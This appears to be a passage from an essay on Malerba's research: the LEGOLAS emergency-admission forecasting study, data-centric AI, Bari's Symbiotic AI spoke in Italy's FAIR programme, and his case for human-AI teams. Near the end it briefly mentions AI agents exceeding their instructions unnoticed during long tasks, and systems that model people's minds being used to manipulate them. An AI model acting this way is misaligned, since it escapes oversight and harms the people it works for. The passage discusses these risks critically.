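Pasquadibisceglie, Appice and Malerba, with Giuseppe Fiameni, used stories again in a study of emergency patients, *Leveraging a large language model (LLM) to predict hospital admissions* (2025). Their method, LEGOLAS, predicts during a visit whether the patient will be admitted to hospital, go home or leave in some other way. An early forecast could give staff more time to find a bed.

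The difficulty is much the same as with the map of towns. A nurse may take one patient's pulse twice and another's nine times, and one patient may receive several drugs and another none. According to Pasquadibisceglie and colleagues, earlier AI methods generally allowed only one value of each kind per visit. Many also used data from the end of the visit, when a forecast is of little use, and gave no explanation for their forecasts.

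LEGOLAS writes out the events of a visit as text. An invented example might begin: "A woman arrived by ambulance with chest pain. At triage her pulse was 110. Twenty minutes later it was 95, and she received aspirin." The text can include every pulse reading, so nobody has to decide in advance which one to keep. As the visit goes on, the text gets longer and the program can predict again.

The team fine-tuned several existing language models, meaning it trained them further on examples of the task. The examples came from MIMICEL, an event log that lists what happened to each patient in order. *Curation and Analysis of MIMICEL* (2025) explains that the log was extracted from MIMIC-IV-ED, a research database of emergency visits, so that researchers could study whole patient journeys. The database covers about 425,000 visits to a Boston hospital between 2011 and 2019.

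LEGOLAS reached an overall accuracy of 0.76, while the related AI methods in the comparison got no higher than 0.66. It was still wrong in about 24% of its predictions.

The team also reported F-scores. For admission, the F-score combines the share of the program's predicted admissions that were correct with the share of actual admissions that it predicted. If the program predicts 100 admissions, 80 of them correctly, and the hospital admits 100 patients in all, both shares are 80% and the F-score is 0.80. After twelve events in a visit, LEGOLAS scored above 0.80 for the two most common outcomes, admission and going home. These scores are weaker evidence of how well it predicts rarer outcomes, such as patients walking out before treatment ends.

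How early the forecast comes depends on the patient, because twelve events is a count, not a length of time. A very sick patient may reach the twelfth event within an hour, while someone with a sprained ankle may go home before reaching it.

The study also identified which events and types of information contributed most to the predictions, which could help a doctor notice when the program relies on something irrelevant. However, the program learned what staff at one American hospital decided, which is not always what the patient needed. If staff sent some patients home too soon, the program would learn to predict that as well. The tests used past records, so they cannot show whether a forecast would shorten anyone's wait or how well LEGOLAS would work in Bari.

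### "Data-Centric AI"

Malerba and Pasquadibisceglie took a more general position in *Data-Centric AI* (2024), which introduced a special issue of the *Journal of Intelligent Information Systems*. They argue that AI research has mostly been "model-centric", with researchers improving the algorithm and treating the data as fixed. These algorithms need huge amounts of data that people have labelled and checked by hand, which has become a bottleneck. Data-centric AI focuses on improving the quality of the data instead.

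Under this approach, a researcher whose program makes too many errors might look for wrong labels or collect more examples of a rare class instead of trying a larger network. The two editors added in the *Journal of Intelligent Information Systems* call for papers for the issue that data should target what a particular system needs to learn. More data is not enough if it only repeats what the system already handles well.

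Malerba's Page Blocks dataset illustrates why labels matter. Two of its class labels may have been swapped, and a better algorithm could not determine which class contains the pictures. He later returned to the subject in *Data-Centric AI Manifesto*, written with eleven co-authors, including Poggi.

Malerba and Pasquadibisceglie also make the stronger claim that better data can bring accuracy that work on models alone cannot. This is plausible where labels are wrong or important cases are missing, but hard to prove in general, since someone may always develop a better model. The hospital study does not settle the question either, because LEGOLAS both changed the data, by turning records into stories, and added a large language model. Either change could have caused the rise from 0.66 to 0.76.

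## Leading the Symbiotic AI part of Italy's FAIR programme

Data-centric AI was also one of the shared themes of FAIR. Italy's EU-financed recovery plan after the Covid-19 pandemic funded the programme. In March 2022 the Ministry of University and Research (MUR) invited universities, research bodies and companies to form large partnerships for basic research. Italy's National Research Council proposed FAIR, with 27 participants in all. MUR's *Future Artificial Intelligence Research (hereafter FAIR)* gives a total cost of €122.0 million, including a ministry grant of €114.5 million.

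The applicants argued that people used AI mostly where mistakes mattered little. Hospitals, public offices and safety-critical industries had been slower to adopt it, mainly because users didn't know enough about the systems' abilities and limits to trust them.

The ministry required a "hub and spoke" structure. The hub, a foundation in Pisa, manages the programme and answers to the ministry. The ten spokes do the research, each on one theme and under one lead institution. Spoke 9, for example, works on AI that takes account of its effect on the environment, under the University of Calabria. FBK's *For a Human-Centered AI* (2023) puts the initial team at 350 researchers, with plans to recruit another 150 on fixed-term contracts and 100 doctoral students. (FBK is a research institute in Trento that leads Spoke 2.)

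Bari leads Spoke 6, Symbiotic AI. Its first partner was INFN, the national institute for nuclear physics, which has used the spoke to study how AI can help collect data from particle experiments.

### How Malerba came to lead Spoke 6

Malerba held the role from the application stage. The University of Bari's *Decreto del Direttore n. 30 del 16/02/2023* names him as scientific head of the university's bid. In August 2022 the ministry advanced 14 partnership proposals to a second round, and in October it approved FAIR's funding. Work began on 2 January 2023, and Bari signed its agreement with the hub that March.

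The date of his formal appointment is less certain. The University of Bari's *Decreto n. 2543* (2024) and *Decreto n. 2609* (2024) both cite a rector's decree, number 406, that made him head of the project on 31 December 2023. But he was already using the title on 13 July 2023, when he asked for a competition to hire a technologist for two years, according to the university's *Decreto del Direttore n. 79 del 13 07 2023* (2023). In 2024 the rector's decrees had reached number 123 by 16 January and number 718 by 28 February, so a decree numbered 406 probably dates from around the end of January, and "31 December 2023" may well be a slip for 31 January 2023.

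None of these decrees gives a reason for choosing him, and the ministry's paper names only institutions. His years as director of the department and of the big data laboratory at CINI, a FAIR partner, would have made him an obvious candidate, but this is an inference.

### Work packages, money and projects

The spoke divides its research into work packages. Malerba listed seven in the slides for a 2025 talk. The University of Bari's *Descrizione progetto e tematiche finanziabili*, written for companies seeking funding, adds an eighth.

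| Work package | Question | Typical subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1 Design | How should designers start from people's needs instead of the algorithm? | User-centred design, emotional AI |
| 6.2 Human understanding | How can a system interpret what people say, do and feel? | Text, audio and video |
| 6.3 User input | When and how should a system use what people tell it? | Combining learned models with logic |
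| 6.4 Understandability | How can people follow a system's reasoning? | Explainable AI, explanations in ordinary language |
| 6.5 Acceptability | How can law and ethics become part of a system's decisions? | Working definitions of ethical principles |
| 6.6 Sustainability | How can AI use less computing and less human labour? | Learning from few labels, reusing models |
| 6.7 Infrastructure | What hardware and software does all this need? | Large datasets, computing on local devices |
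| 6.8 Pilots | Does symbiotic AI help with real problems? | Trials with companies |

Several of these packages continue work that Bari's groups were already doing. Malerba's group had worked on explainable models and on learning from positive examples alone. Semeraro brought his work on language to the human understanding package. *Human Understanding Capabilities of Symbiotic AI systems in FAIR* (Amodio, Antonucci and colleagues, 2023) lists thirteen people on that package, including mathematicians and neuroscientists.

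Bari's share of the FAIR grant was €10,111,265, just under 9% of the total. That covers only the university, so the whole spoke, which includes INFN, probably had somewhat more. For comparison, FBK reported €10 million over three years for the spoke it leads.

Bari also ran two competitions for outside groups, with about €2.1 million for research organisations and €1.4 million for companies. As head of the project, Malerba chose the judges, picking those for the company bids from a list that FAIR supplied. Each panel had one member from Bari and two from elsewhere. Malerba sat on three panels himself, for legal design, big data technology and medium-sized company pilots. Semeraro and Ceci each sat on two. The judges had to declare that they had no conflict of interest. The research competition drew ten bids for nine places.

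The funding for companies was open only to firms in southern Italy and was meant to pay for eight pilots, with grants from about €98,000 for a start-up to €295,000 for a large project. Companies had to spend 53% of each grant on a feasibility study, 27% on research and prototypes, and 20% on testing. On these budgets, a pilot could test whether an idea was workable but would rarely lead to a finished product. Two of the firms, Martec and Logogramma, worked on industrial robots, and a third, Planetek Italia, worked on satellite observation of the Earth.

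By 2025 the spoke involved six universities, one national research body (INFN) and thirteen companies, and had funded nineteen projects, by Malerba's count. His slides list eighteen of them.

### Two results, and the end of the funding

In December 2025 FAIR presented its results at a conference in Rome. According to Fondazione FAIR's *Preliminary Agenda*, Giovanna Castellano of Bari, who had worked with Malerba on predicting business processes, was to speak on measuring blood pressure without contact. Each heartbeat slightly changes how much light the skin reflects, and a video camera can record the change. A deep neural network can learn to estimate blood pressure from these changes, so the patient needs no cuff. This could help with low-cost monitoring of frail people, one of the uses that Bari had suggested to companies. It also fits the spoke's work on reading human signals, although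 such measurement is still some way short of cooperation between people and AI.

The other result is a review of research on the EU's AI Act, which sets stricter rules for riskier AI systems. In *Building Symbiotic Artificial Intelligence*, Calvano, Curci and colleagues (2025) asked which principles should guide the design of symbiotic AI systems that comply with the Act. They ran five searches of Scopus, a database of academic papers, covering 2022 to 2024, and found 762 records, or 604 without duplicates. They excluded 365 of these based on titles and keywords, then read the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of the rest and kept 58.

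From these they drew four principles: transparency, fairness, protection and "automation level", meaning how much a system does without people. The last covers two arrangements, a human "in the loop" and a human "on the loop". If a hospital used a program like LEGOLAS to reserve beds, a nurse in the loop would have to approve each reservation, while a nurse on the loop would watch the program reserve beds by itself and could step in. Calvano and colleagues also found three broader properties, trustworthiness, robustness and sustainability, but noted that a system can have all three without being symbiotic.

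The review is more about lawful AI than symbiosis. Of its 762 records, 753 came from the two broadest searches and one came from the search that combined "symbiotic AI" with the AI Act. The principles therefore come almost entirely from papers on other kinds of AI. Most of the 58 papers discussed the law in general terms and proposed no technical solutions, so designers still have to work out how to implement the four principles.

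Rosa Lanzilotti, who co-wrote the review, led the design package, and the IVU Laboratory's *FAIR WP 6.1* lists the package's end date as 31 December 2025. FBK lists the whole FAIR programme as closed, with an end date of 30 April 2026, so the programme probably received a four-month extension. The partners had planned from the start to keep the hub running afterwards by offering services. At the Rome conference they held a session on FAIR's future after the recovery plan, and six research teams pitched their projects to investors.

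### The argument for symbiotic AI

Malerba set out the thinking behind the spoke in *Ripensare l'intelligenza artificiale* ("Rethinking artificial intelligence"), a short paper for a conference in Bari in May 2025. Its premise is that AI researchers have mostly tried to build systems that work alone. He gives several reasons for this: the main methods of machine learning lend themselves to it, companies hope to save on labour, and many researchers inherited from Descartes an idea of the mind as pure calculation, separate from the body and its surroundings.

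He then makes a series of objections to autonomous AI:

- Full autonomy is often an illusion. People label the data and choose what a system should aim for, even if nobody sees them do it.
- Models that learn from data are opaque, so it is hard to check a decision or to establish who is responsible for a mistake.
- People who have no part in a decision can't step in when something goes wrong.
- Autonomous systems are brittle, meaning that they often fail in situations their training did not cover.
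- A system can work perfectly in the technical sense and still break social norms or ignore what people need.
- Such systems can't negotiate what a vague request means, as two people would.

Malerba concludes that AI should work in teams with people. To do this, the system needs a "theory of mind", the ability to work out what its partners know, want and intend. The people must also be able to understand the system's reasons and limits.

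In the bakery, an autonomous program would forecast sales and order the flour. A symbiotic one would also take into account that the baker minds throwing bread away more than running out. It would prompt the baker for details of Saturday's street festival, which the old receipts don't cover, and show why it suggests ten sacks, so that the baker could correct it.

Malerba's strongest claim is that AI must become symbiotic or risk being misaligned with people's values, needs and expectations. He expects symbiotic AI to ease fears about jobs, reduce discrimination, and improve privacy and security. But he headed one of the last slides of his talk "Simbiotica sì, ma senza esagerare" (symbiotic, yes, but without overdoing it) and added that his version is far from other visions of symbiotic AI. He probably meant ideas such as brain implants that join a person to a machine.

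### Do mixed teams do better?

Malerba's main evidence for mixed teams is freestyle chess, in which players may consult a program during the game. Teams of people and programs won some tournaments in 2005. The best-known winners that year were two amateurs with three ordinary computers, who beat grandmasters. They were good at deciding which program to consult and when to trust it. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner can seldom improve their moves, so the example may describe a temporary stage when people and programs each found moves that the other missed.

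The evidence from other tasks is mixed. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people were stronger than the AI and to make results worse when the AI was stronger. The losses were mostly in tasks that involved choosing between options, and results were better in tasks that involved creating things such as text.

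Even a skilled doctor can make a program's results worse by overruling it. Suppose a program sorts 100 X-rays into "broken" and "not broken" and gets 90 right. A doctor overrules it on 12, correcting 4 mistakes but introducing 8, so the team gets 86 right. For the team to beat the program, the doctor would have to be right in more than half of the cases where they disagree.

Malerba could fairly reply that few of these experiments tested symbiotic AI in his sense, since the programs had no model of their human partners. But his argument also relies on explanations, and Vaccaro and colleagues did not find that explaining the AI's answers made a significant difference to how well the teams did. The finding also matters for his hope about jobs, because if companies want autonomous AI partly for cheaper labour, as he says, they are unlikely to pay for a person as well unless the team does better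 work.

His premise about hidden human choices is true, but symbiotic systems depend on such choices too. His objection about brittleness is weaker than it used to be, since AI agents now complete long programming tasks on their own. That also makes his premise about shutting people out more important. If an agent misreads or exceeds its instructions early in a long task, the mistake may go unnoticed for hours while the agent acts on it many times.

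A person could approve every step, but that would lose most of the time the agent saves. A separate FAIR theme covered a compromise called "adjustable autonomy", in which a system detects when it has reached the limits of what it can do alone and requests supervision. This would address much of Malerba's concern about control without requiring the system to model anyone's mind.

The claim that only symbiotic AI can be aligned is the hardest to defend. A system that understands what people want may not act on it, and a good model of someone's beliefs and feelings is also useful for manipulating them. Such a model also needs personal data, which is hard to reconcile with the promise of better privacy. The case for AI that people can understand and correct is much stronger.

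### What "symbiosis" means for a machine

The word "symbiotic" is hard to apply to AI because in biology symbiosis is a relationship between living things. The computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider applied the idea to people and computers in 1960. He proposed that people would set the goals and suggest hypotheses, and computers would process the data to test the hypotheses.

In *A Human-Centred Approach to Symbiotic AI*, which Malerba cites, Carnevale, Lombardi and Lisi ask whether the comparison with biological symbiosis still works. Lisi worked with Malerba on finding patterns in maps, and Carnevale and Lombardi work in Bari's humanities department. They point out that today's AI can learn and improve but has no drive to keep itself alive, and perhaps no machine can have one.

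If symbiosis is a bond between two intelligent beings, whether people can live in symbiosis with machines still depends on what counts as intelligent. If anything that organises itself to solve problems is intelligent, then even a mushroom is, and people already live in symbiosis with their phones. If intelligence requires something like an animal's brain, symbiosis will be possible only when a machine can match an animal. If only humans are intelligent, symbiosis is either far in the future or science fiction.

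Carnevale and colleagues therefore take a constructivist view, in which people create meaning by interacting with one another and with the things they use. "Symbiosis, in essence, does not exist", they write, meaning that it can't be found inside an algorithm. It develops, to a greater or lesser degree, as people use a system, make choices with it and take responsibility for the results. The same forecasting program could be like a partner in one bakery and more like a boss in another where the staff may not question its instructions.

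They propose to assess each system in the setting where people use it, under five headings: the AI model, the kind of symbiosis, the data, proportionality, and governance, including who is responsible for what. Proportionality is whether the purpose justifies using AI at all, given the risks.

The constructivist account fits the evidence on teams better than Malerba's does, because it allows that a partnership may work in one place and fail in another. But it also weakens his conclusion, because he writes as if engineers could build symbiosis into a system. On this account they can only make it more likely, and nobody can tell whether they have succeeded until people have worked with the system for a while.
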